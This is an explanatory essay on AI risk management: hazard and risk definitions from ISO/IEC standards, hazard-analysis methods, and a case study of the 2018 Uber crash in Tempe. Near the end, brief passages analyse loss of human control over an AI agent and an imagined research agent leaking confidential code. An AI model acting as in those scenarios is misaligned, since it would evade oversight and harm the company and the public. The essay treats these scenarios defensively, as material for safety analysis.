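# Risk management as a way to prevent harm from AI

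## What is risk management, and what do its terms mean?

Risk management is the process of finding what could cause harm, judging how likely and severe that harm would be, and reducing the risk to a level that someone has decided to accept. Engineers apply it to nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices, and banks and insurers apply versions of it to financial risks. Standards bodies, governments and developers now apply it to artificial intelligence, including frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

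Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a short document for people who draft safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard can cause harm only when people, property or the environment are exposed to it, which the guide calls a hazardous situation. A safeguard, which standards often call a control, is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

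The definition of harm needs to change for AI. A hiring system that rejects people because of their ethnicity may not damage their health or property, but it interferes with a fundamental right. From here on, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property, infrastructure or the environment counts when it leads to one of these, for example when an attack on a power grid cuts power to a hospital. The everyday word "damage" has the same sense.

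ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk. ISO/IEC note that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and the guide therefore advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Similarly, calling an AI model "safe" conveys little until the developer states which risks it examined and how much of each remains.

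### Two definitions of risk

"Risk" has two standard definitions, which can lead to quite different work. ISO 31000, a general guideline for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, so the definition covers unexpectedly strong sales as well as an unexpected lawsuit. ISO's Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

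An example with invented figures shows how the definitions differ. A company sells a chatbot that advises people with medical symptoms whether to see a doctor. It estimates a 1 in 100 chance of one fatal mistake in the coming year, and expects such a mistake to cost it $5 million in compensation. Its expected loss is 0.01 × $5 million, or $50,000. The company pays $70,000 for an insurance policy that covers the whole claim. This is good risk management under ISO 31000, because it replaces an uncertain and possibly ruinous cost with a small known one, but it does not reduce risk as Guide 51 defines it, because the chance that a patient dies is still 1 in 100.

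*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes the same distinction. It uses "mitigation" instead of ISO 31000's broader term "treatment" to exclude options that do not themselves reduce harm, such as transferring or accepting a risk.

A company's interests often coincide with other people's. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, calls the two approaches "organisational" and "product safety", and gives the example of a system that processes personal data unlawfully. The company faces legal costs and damage to its reputation, and the people concerned lose their privacy. But the post also mentions a system that works properly, makes money and causes addiction in some of its users. A company that looked only at its own objectives might not see the addiction as a problem until someone sued.

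From here on, "risk" means the probability and severity of harm. The people an AI system could hurt may have no stake in its developer's objectives, and they need protection whether or not their injury also harms the developer. Similarly, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) do not use ISO 31000's definition, because the risks of advanced AI extend beyond the developer to society at large. They add that many experts object to counting good outcomes as risk. Ziosi and colleagues take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and, where possible, their content from Guide 51.

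This choice leaves benefits out of the definition of risk. If a diagnostic tool saves many patients and injures a few, only the injuries count as its risk. People consider the benefits when they set an acceptance criterion, a rule made in advance for deciding whether a risk may be taken.

### What can happen, how likely it is, and what follows

Guide 51 doesn't specify how to combine probability with severity. The simplest way is to multiply them, but this loses information. A 1 in 10 chance of killing one person and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing 100,000 people both come to 0.1 expected deaths, though very few regulators would treat them alike.

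Risk analysts therefore tend to keep the parts separate. Touzet and colleagues trace this practice to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a triplet: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. In symbols, risk is a set of triplets,

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequences, with one triplet for every scenario on the list. For the symptom chatbot, with a million conversations a year and figures that are again invented, two of the triplets might look like this:

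| What can happen | How likely it is | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a heart attack in unusual words, the chatbot advises rest, and the user delays calling an ambulance | 1 in 200,000 conversations, or about 5 a year | Death or lasting heart damage for one person each time |
| An intruder copies the stored conversations | 1 in 50 in any given year | 300,000 people lose the privacy of their medical details |

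Multiplying the intrusion's probability by the number of people it would harm gives an average of 6,000 people a year. But in 49 years out of 50 nobody loses anything, and in the remaining one 300,000 people do. The harm from missed heart attacks is fairly steady by comparison. A company that saw only the averages could easily prepare for the wrong thing.

Each row describes a risk scenario, which is a sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. A risk model is a set of these scenarios with estimates of the probability and severity of each. Its weakness is that a scenario nobody thought of has no row, so the model in effect treats it as impossible.

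The triplet also helps in reading what AI developers publish. A model's score on a test of biological or hacking knowledge doesn't show what could go wrong, how likely it is, or how severe the harm would be. Touzet and colleagues found in 2025 that public attempts to estimate AI risk were largely limited to such scores. They argue that capabilities are sources of risk and belong among the inputs of a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood.

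### Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty

A figure such as "1 in 200,000" reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains even when the odds are known exactly.

If the chatbot's maker tests it on 1,000 recorded cases in a language it has not handled before and finds 20 wrong answers, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. With 100,000 cases and 2,000 wrong answers, the range narrows to between 1.9% and 2.1%. The extra cases reduced epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more information can reduce.

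Now suppose we know that the rate of wrong answers is exactly 2%. We still can't tell which of tomorrow's users will get one, or how many will. Among 1,000 users, the number would usually be between 11 and 29. Uncertainty of this kind, which more testing can't reduce, is called aleatory.

For advanced AI the epistemic kind dominates, and Touzet and colleagues give several reasons. There is little historical data, and analysis of AI risk has large gaps. Developers know things that outsiders do not, partly because outside researchers often cannot examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The most basic reason is how these systems are made. An aircraft engineer can work out from the design roughly what load will break a wing. Developers of a large AI model have no comparable design, because an automatic procedure adjusted billions or trillions of weights to fit data,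 and the developers did not assemble the model from parts whose function they understood. Research into how models work internally has so far been of limited help. Laboratory tests cannot settle how a model will behave in other surroundings, with other users or alongside other AI systems.

This is less true of some AI systems than of others. A tool that does one job many thousands of times a day, with someone recording the outcomes, can build up a track record much as a machine part does, and much of the remaining uncertainty about it may then be chance. There is no long run of past cases to show whether a new frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. Any probability given for that is somebody's judgement, and it should change, perhaps a lot, as evidence comes in. Touzet and colleagues suggest that building scenarios can itself reduce the uncertainty. That seems only partly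 right, because a scenario shows which facts are missing, but someone still has to find them.

### The five steps

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The names vary a little between standards, and in practice the steps don't always follow this order.

During planning, the team decides what the system is for, who will use it, where its boundaries lie and how much risk will be acceptable. The plan also has to cover what ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The chatbot's maker may intend it for adults with minor complaints, but parents will ask it about their babies. The team should set the acceptance criteria at this stage because a team with a finished product has a strong incentive to find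 its risks acceptable.

In identification, the team lists the sources of risk, the events that might follow from them, the existing safeguards, and the consequences. The result is a set of scenarios without numbers, like the table above with its middle column blank.

During analysis, the team uses its own tests and outside information to estimate how likely each scenario is and how bad it would be. It uses numbers where the evidence supports them and otherwise uses ratings such as "low" or "severe". Some methods lie in between. The British government, for instance, scores threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on common scales in its National Risk Register so that readers can compare them.

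Evaluation means comparing the estimates with the criteria set in the planning stage. If the chatbot's maker decided to accept no more than one missed heart attack a year, an estimate of five does not meet the criterion.

Mitigation then reduces the risk until it meets the criterion. The company might program the chatbot to refer everyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency services. If that catches nine out of ten of the cases the chatbot would have missed, the yearly figure falls from five to 0.5, and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after mitigation, meets the criterion. The team then has to check for new risks, because a safeguard against one risk can create another. In this case, many needless ambulance calls might delay help for other people.

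Monitoring, record-keeping and consultation with the people affected continue throughout. Monitoring matters even when nobody changes the software. If use of the chatbot grows from one million conversations a year to three million, missed heart attacks rise from 0.5 to 1.5 a year, and a risk that was acceptable no longer is. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) notes that some AI systems also keep adapting as they learn, and that the law and customers' expectations change too.

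Risk assessment is the part of risk management that consists of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. (Guide 51 treats identification as part of analysis, but includes the same steps.) Risk management is the whole process, which also includes planning beforehand, mitigation afterwards, and monitoring. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters in practice because a company can publish a careful and honest risk assessment without making its users any safer.

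### The main general documents

None of the general documents is legally binding by itself, although a law or contract can make one binding. ISO 31000 and Guide 51 apply well beyond AI. The current edition of ISO 31000 dates from 2018. According to ISO's catalogue entry for *Risk management*, a third edition is in preparation, and ISO closed comments on a committee draft on 1 March 2026. Guide 51 dates from 2014, and ISO/IEC began a periodic review of it in October 2024.

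The closest AI-specific counterpart to ISO 31000 is ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on risk management published in 2023. Its first edition was still current in March 2026. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice about AI to some of the clauses. For several of the principles, the entry is only "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018." It also keeps the organisational definition of risk, and ISO/IEC acknowledge in a note that the competing definitions often cause confusion.

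ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, concerns the organisation more than the individual risk. It sets requirements for an AI management system, that is, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation of any size runs its AI work. The 2023 text remains in use, and European standards bodies adopted it on 18 March 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026). Because the standard sets requirements, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice, an outside auditor can check whether a company meets them. The audit shows whether the company has an orderly system, but it does not directly show whether its products carry little risk.

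Ziosi and colleagues observe that both standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, such as reading X-rays or scoring loan applications. This is a limitation from the planning step onward, because the maker of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it, whereas the maker of a loan-scoring system can state its intended use in a sentence. What a general-purpose model can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues judge the available methods for anticipating misuse to be immature, particularly for frontier systems. The five steps still apply to general-purpose models, but these standards give developers less help in carrying them out.

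The best-known American document is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation and every stage of the work. Map corresponds roughly to the planning and identification steps, measure to analysis, and manage to evaluation and mitigation. Leone de Castris classes the framework as organisational, but its stated scope includes risks to individuals and society, so it partly fits both definitions of risk.

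Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is still current, but the framework's web page states that NIST is revising it. If NIST keeps to its plans, a new version will replace it soon. NIST added a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024, which goes somewhat beyond narrow systems, and released a concept note for another profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. The framework is now listed under an unexpected heading, because NIST's topic page for AI is now its *Super intelligence* (2017).

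Part of the revision follows from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers could still examine those subjects on their own, but many organisations use a framework like this one as a checklist for identifying risks, and a team is less likely to look for a harm that isn't on its checklist.

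## How does a hazard turn into harm?

A bottle of strong painkillers is a hazard because the tablets could poison someone. While the bottle stays in a locked cupboard, nobody is in danger. If a parent leaves the cupboard open and a toddler can reach the bottle, that is a hazardous situation. If the toddler swallows some tablets and falls ill, the illness is the harm. Risk combines how likely a poisoning is with how severe it would be.

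The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026, prEN 18228) applies this chain to AI. Its main definitions are reproduced in a companion CEN-CENELEC draft on record-keeping, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1). As in the definitions given earlier, a hazard is any potential source of harm, and harm includes interference with fundamental rights.

Events connect a hazard to a hazardous situation. CEN-CENELEC define an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. The parent opening the cupboard is an event, and so is a childproof cap failing to lock. Usually several events have to coincide, although some AI harms build up gradually without any single trigger.

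People can suffer harm without noticing it. CEN-CENELEC count interference with a right as harm whether or not the person is aware of it. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring system may never learn why, so a company that waits for complaints will miss some of the harm it causes.

### When is a security flaw a hazard?

CEN-CENELEC note in their definition of a hazard that threats and vulnerabilities to the AI system are hazards only if they are themselves a source of harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and a threat is something that might exploit it.

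Suppose attackers can flood a system with requests until it stops working. If the system recommends films, the company loses some revenue and its customers choose a film themselves, so the attack is a security problem but not a hazard. If the system monitors hospital patients for dangerous heart rhythms, the same attack is a hazard because it could leave a patient without help.

The note keeps the analysis focused on people. A security team normally starts by asking what could damage the system, but even a complete list of those threats would leave out harms that need no attacker, such as a perfectly secure chatbot telling someone the wrong dose of a medicine.

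### A worked example

One view is that the hazard in that case is the medicine, and the wrong answer is an event that exposes someone to it. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, notes that incorrect information cannot harm people directly and is one element in a chain of causes. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* applies the same reasoning to software, which strictly speaking only contributes to a sequence of events.

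The draft European definition of a hazard is broad enough to cover the chatbot's tendency to give wrong doses. Calling that tendency the hazard is more useful here than calling the medicine the hazard, because the developer can change the chatbot but not the medicine. The choice of label doesn't affect the number of injuries, as long as the analyst writes down the whole sequence of events.

Now for some invented figures. A chatbot answers 10 million questions a year about medicine doses, and 1 in 10,000 of its answers is dangerously wrong. Of the users who receive a wrong answer, 1 in 20 acts on it without checking. Of those, 1 in 10 suffers a serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries is

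10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 5 a year.

| Event counted | How often per question | How many a year |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a dangerously wrong answer | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| A user acts on a wrong answer without checking | 1 in 200,000 | 50 |
| A user suffers a serious injury | 1 in 2 million | 5 |

The company could truthfully advertise that 99.99% of its chatbot's answers contain no dangerous error, and a newspaper could just as truthfully report that the chatbot gives nearly three dangerous answers a day. Both figures measure how often the chatbot makes dangerous errors, not how many people get hurt.

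The same risk of injury can look negligible or serious depending on whether it is stated per question or per year. A 5 in 10 million chance of serious injury per question sounds too small to worry about, but over 10 million questions a year it amounts to about five seriously injured people. Someone deciding whether to ask a single question needs the per-question figure, while the company needs the yearly one because it is responsible for all 10 million answers.

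### Splitting the probability in two

The international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), usually goes by its number, ISO 14971. An annex to it splits the probability of harm into two parts. P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that the hazardous situation then leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm:

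P = P₁ × P₂.

If the hazardous situation is a user receiving a dangerously wrong answer, P₁ is 1 in 10,000. P₂ is 1/20 × 1/10, or 1 in 200. The product is 1 in 2 million, as before.

Another analyst might say that the hazardous situation begins only when the user acts on the answer. Then P₁ is 1 in 200,000 and P₂ is 1 in 10, and the product is still 1 in 2 million. But the result will be wrong if two teams define the hazardous situation differently and then combine their figures. If the software team supplies a P₁ of 1 in 10,000 and the medical team supplies a P₂ of 1 in 10, the calculation leaves out the users who check the answer, and gives 100 injuries a year instead of five.

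A company also has to estimate P₂ for the people who are in the hazardous situation. Users may check a strange-looking dose more often than an ordinary one, so a survey of how often they check answers in general could give the wrong figure. The company would need a separate P₂ for each degree of harm, since a wrong dose is more likely to cause nausea than death.

Specialists disagree about whether splitting the probability into P₁ and P₂ is worthwhile. An anonymous contributor to the online discussion *Probability of Occurrence* (2023) wrote that the medical-device industry had conventionally used a single probability. Dan O'Leary, quoted in Bills (2023), argued that manufacturers should never use P₁ and P₂, calling them "pedagogical and not practical". O'Leary also pointed out that the annex is informative, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

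Separating the two probabilities seems useful for AI because they depend on different evidence. Developers can test a chatbot to estimate how often it gives wrong doses, but they can't learn from those tests how many users will consult a pharmacist or how an overdose affects the kidneys.

The split also helps when harm is rare. A chatbot with a tenth of the users and the same error rates would cause an average of one serious injury every two years. It would cause none in about six years out of ten, so its maker might conclude that it was safe. But it would still give about 100 dangerously wrong answers a year, and a maker that looked for them would find the problem much sooner.

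### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram shows the chain together with the safeguards that could break it, which its users call barriers. One critical event goes in the middle. The causes that could lead to it fan out to the left, and its possible consequences fan out to the right. Preventive barriers sit between the causes and the event, and mitigating barriers sit between the event and the consequences. For the dose chatbot, part of the diagram might look like this:

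| Causes | Preventive barriers | Critical event | Mitigating barriers | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot confuses milligrams with micrograms | Software compares each dose with a medicines database | A user receives a dangerously wrong answer | A pharmacist notices the mistake | The user never takes the wrong dose |
| The chatbot gives an adult dose for a child | The chatbot asks for the patient's age and weight | (the same event) | A poison helpline sends the user to hospital | The patient takes the wrong dose but recovers |

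The hazardous situation is in the middle of the diagram. Barriers on the left lower P₁, and those on the right lower P₂ or the severity of the harm. An empty space on either side shows where no barrier separates a cause from the hazardous situation, or the hazardous situation from harm.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for a much less familiar event, the loss of effective human control over a powerful AI agent. Their preventive barriers include limits on computing power, tools for examining a model's internal workings, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Their mitigating barriers include incident response plans and an internationally coordinated shutdown. Some of these barriers are weaker than they might look in the diagram. Red teaming, for example, can reveal a problem, but it helps prevent harm only if the developer then fixes the problem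 or holds the model back.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

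The car was a Volvo SUV on which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own experimental driving system. The software drove, and an employee in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

The hazard was a car travelling at up to 45 mph, controlled by software whose designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The hazardous situation arose when Herzberg walked into the road ahead of the car, where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away.

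The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. It switched back and forth several times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

At that point the car could still have braked. But Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed the software to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, without alerting the operator. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. By then braking could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. If the collision is the critical event in a bow-tie diagram, braking hard to reduce the force of the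 impact is a mitigating barrier, and Uber had ruled it out.

Volvo had also fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with both systems on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may be somewhat optimistic. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

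The remaining barrier was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two employees in each car, and the second might have noticed the danger or the phone. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

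Uber's supervision was weak too. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though between April 2017 and February 2018 the company had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. Uber had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Arizona did not require companies to apply for approval before testing such cars.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. Given the chain of events, Uber's decisions seem to deserve more weight. The one-second delay, the limits on braking and the decision to switch off Volvo's systems all depended on an alert operator. Decades of research cited by the NTSB show that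 people are poor at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails, yet Uber had made one person the backup for almost everything else.

The absence of earlier deaths gave little reassurance, because the hazardous situation was already common. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents across its test programme, none of which involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. But operators told investigators that they often met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this.

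Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, and programmed the software to expect people to cross anywhere. It had also put two employees back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Because the crash involved a prototype from 2018, it isn't evidence of how safe today's driverless taxis are.

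### A capability is not a risk

A model's dangerous abilities are only sources of risk, although people often call them risks. The risk from a model that can write convincing fraudulent emails also depends on who uses it, whom they attack and how good the victims' defences are.

Touzet and colleagues illustrate this with an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches according to what could happen next. In their example, a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can devise sophisticated phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or access. The branches depend on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect those attacks, and, if they don't, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcome could be a minor disruption or a widespread power failure, even though the model's capability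 is the same in both cases.

Perset and Aranda (2024) give a simpler example in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The risk from an explosion at a chemical plant is greater if many people live nearby, because the explosion would hurt more people even though it is no more likely to happen.

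Some research on the safety of frontier AI covers only catastrophes, which one group of researchers defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) ask whether goal misspecification, in which developers train a system towards a goal that differs from what they want, becomes a hazardous event only when the damage could be that large. Under the definitions used here, which separate hazard from risk, goal misspecification is a hazard whenever it could cause harm, and the size of the harm is counted as severity. A developer may still decide to deal with the potential catastrophes first.

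Capability tests are still useful because a reliable finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is strong evidence of low risk. For example, a model that can't help anyone design a weapon can't contribute to harm in that way. A high score is much weaker evidence of high risk.

### What the OECD means by an "AI hazard"

The OECD treats an AI hazard as something that happens. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". They explicitly include near misses, events that could have led to an incident but did not.

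The OECD's definition differs from the engineering one, in which a hazard is a source of harm and can exist for years without causing any. In the engineering sense, the dose chatbot has one hazard, its tendency to give wrong doses. Under the OECD's definition, the five dangerously wrong answers that led to serious injuries are incidents, and each of the other 995 could count as an AI hazard. In Tempe, any earlier occasion when an operator had to brake for a pedestrian the software had missed would have been an AI hazard. Herzberg's death was a serious AI incident.

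The OECD wanted terms for reporting failures of AI systems. *Name it to tame it* explains that shared definitions should help regulators in different countries record these failures and learn from them. Events are easier to report and count than tendencies. However, the OECD's sense of "hazard" isn't entirely separate from the engineering sense, because Perset and Aranda also count elements of a system's design and training as hazards.

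The OECD's list of harms is also broader. It includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation, which the OECD treats as harm to property. If a pricing system's mistake costs a retailer a million dollars but affects nobody's health or rights, the OECD counts that as an AI incident, but it is not harm as defined here.

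## How are hazards found before they cause harm?

A team can search for hazards before an accident reveals them. Three well-known methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Each gives the team a fixed set of questions to ask about every part of a system, so the search depends less on what happens to come to mind.

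One invented example illustrates all three. A doctors' surgery uses an AI system to sort messages patients send through its website. The system marks each message as urgent or routine and sends the patient an automatic reply. A nurse reads urgent messages first and routine ones within two days.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA starts from the steps or parts of a system and works forward to the consequences of their failure. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how hospitals do it. A team of people from different professions draws the process as a flowchart and lists the ways each step could fail, with the causes and effects. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number of up to 1,000, and the team deals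 first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

Two rows of an FMEA for the surgery might look like this:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system drops a photograph attached to a message | The nurse gives vaguer advice | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| The system marks a message about a serious infection as routine | The patient suffers lasting injury | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

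The two failures get the same priority, although one is mostly a nuisance and the other could disable someone. If the team adds one point to both severity scores, the lost photograph rises to 256 and the missed infection to 216, which puts the less harmful failure first. Shebl and colleagues use the same scores to show what is wrong with the calculation. The scores are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and multiplying the scores therefore has no clear meaning. A team can still find the list of failures useful without relying on the ranking.

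Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA doesn't suit AI because engineers designed it for hardware. Hardware parts break at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of its design, and only a design change will remove the fault. FMEA also examines parts one at a time, so a team can miss harm that arises from the way they interact. These are good reasons not to rely on FMEA for a general-purpose model, but they count for less at the surgery, where a flowchart of what staff and software do gives the team something definite to search. Hospitals already use FMEA for prescribing, which isn't hardware either. In the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 of the 62 studies used it.

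### Hazard and operability studies

A HAZOP team looks for departures from what the designers intended. Ziosi and colleagues describe how the team takes each parameter of a process, such as the flow through a pipe, and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For each combination, the team asks what could cause that deviation and what would follow. Here are three guide words applied to one function of the surgery's system, marking messages as urgent:

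| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The system does not mark an emergency as urgent | The nurse reads the message two days later |
| More | The system marks far too many messages as urgent | The nurse takes hours to reach the real emergencies |
| Late | The system sorts messages in batches, once an hour | An emergency waits up to an hour before the nurse can see it |

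Most people would think of the first problem without help, but the second is easier to overlook because marking too many messages as urgent seems cautious. The word "more" makes the team consider it.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is similar to HAZOP but quicker. The team asks "what if" questions based on broader prompts, such as timing or amount. Both techniques work best when somebody can say what the system is supposed to do, which is much easier for the surgery than for the developer of a general-purpose model.

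### STAMP and STPA

STPA is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while it stays within certain constraints, such as "the car must not drive into a person". Controllers, which can be software, operators, managers or regulators, keep it there by giving commands and receiving feedback. Each controller acts on its own picture of what is going on, which Leveson calls a process model. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, for example because a process model is wrong or feedback never arrives. This can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

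The crash in Tempe fits this theory well. The one-second delay in braking worked as Uber's engineers intended, but it relied on an alert operator, and the company had little feedback about whether its operators were paying attention. Listing the chain of events shows how the car came to hit Elaine Herzberg, and STAMP also explains why the people in charge had left such a crash possible.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out the four stages of the method, which the surgery can follow.

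The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, in this case a patient dying or suffering lasting injury because treatment came too late. It then names the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. (This is closer to what other standards call a hazardous situation.) One hazard is that a patient who needs emergency treatment is waiting for the surgery to reply. The team then restates this hazard as a constraint that no patient who needs emergency treatment may be left waiting for a reply.

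Next, the team maps who controls what. The system directs the nurse's attention by marking messages. It also influences patients through its automatic reply to urgent messages, which reads, "We have marked your message as urgent and a nurse will read it first." The nurse telephones patients. The practice manager sets the nurse's hours and hears about false alarms. The map has a gap, because the system receives no signal showing whether the nurse has read a message.

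In the third stage the team takes every command on the map and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "mark this message as urgent", the results might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The system doesn't give it | A message about a heart attack goes into the routine queue |
| The system gives it, and this causes a hazard | The patient reads the automatic reply and waits for a nurse who is not on duty |
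| The system gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The mark appears after the nurse has checked the queue for the last time that day |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The patient writes again to add a detail, and the system removes the mark before the nurse has read either message |

Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen. In one scenario for the second row, a woman with a tight chest writes to the surgery at seven on a Friday evening. The system correctly marks her message as urgent and sends its reply. She assumes a nurse is about to read her message, so she doesn't call an ambulance, but the nurse doesn't read it until Monday morning.

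The system recognised the emergency, the website delivered the message, and the nurse worked the agreed hours, so no part failed. A test of the system's accuracy would count this message as a success, and a more accurate system would send the same reply to more of the people who ought to be calling an ambulance. The hazard comes from the combination of the reply and the nurse's hours, which different people probably decided. Once the team has seen the hazard, it can easily fix it by changing the out-of-hours reply to tell patients with urgent symptoms to call the emergency services.

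A HAZOP team could have found the same problem by applying the guide word "late" to the nurse's work and then considering what the patient would do meanwhile. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA can find such causes. STPA's advantage is that its map includes the patient, the nurse and the manager from the start.

### Adapting the methods to frontier AI

In 2025, Mylius examined the safety frameworks of several frontier AI companies and found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but no description of a systematic method. To show what System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could add, Mylius applied it to an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. An earlier paper had sketched an argument that safeguards could make such an agent safe.

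The analysis started from a list of 18 hazards and followed one of them through all four stages. Some of the causes it identified were technical, such as a bug in a safeguard and the lack of a check that the safeguard had worked. Others involved people. In one scenario, staff notice that something is wrong but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist.

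The earlier sketch did not state several of these causes explicitly, though it was not meant to be exhaustive. The study did not have a second team search the same scenario by ordinary discussion, so it can't show how many of the causes such a team would have missed. Mylius also reports a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Google says that finding the defects they identified at the outset would have allowed it to prevent at least four major incidents. The modest effort this took is encouraging, but the trial concerned reliability, not injuries to people.

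In STPA, the analyst chooses which losses count. Mylius's demonstration examines the loss of a company's intellectual property, and the other five losses on its list, which include reputation and money, are also the company's. Mylius notes that a full analysis might consider other parties too. If an analyst leaves out the people an AI system could hurt, the later stages of the analysis won't cover them.

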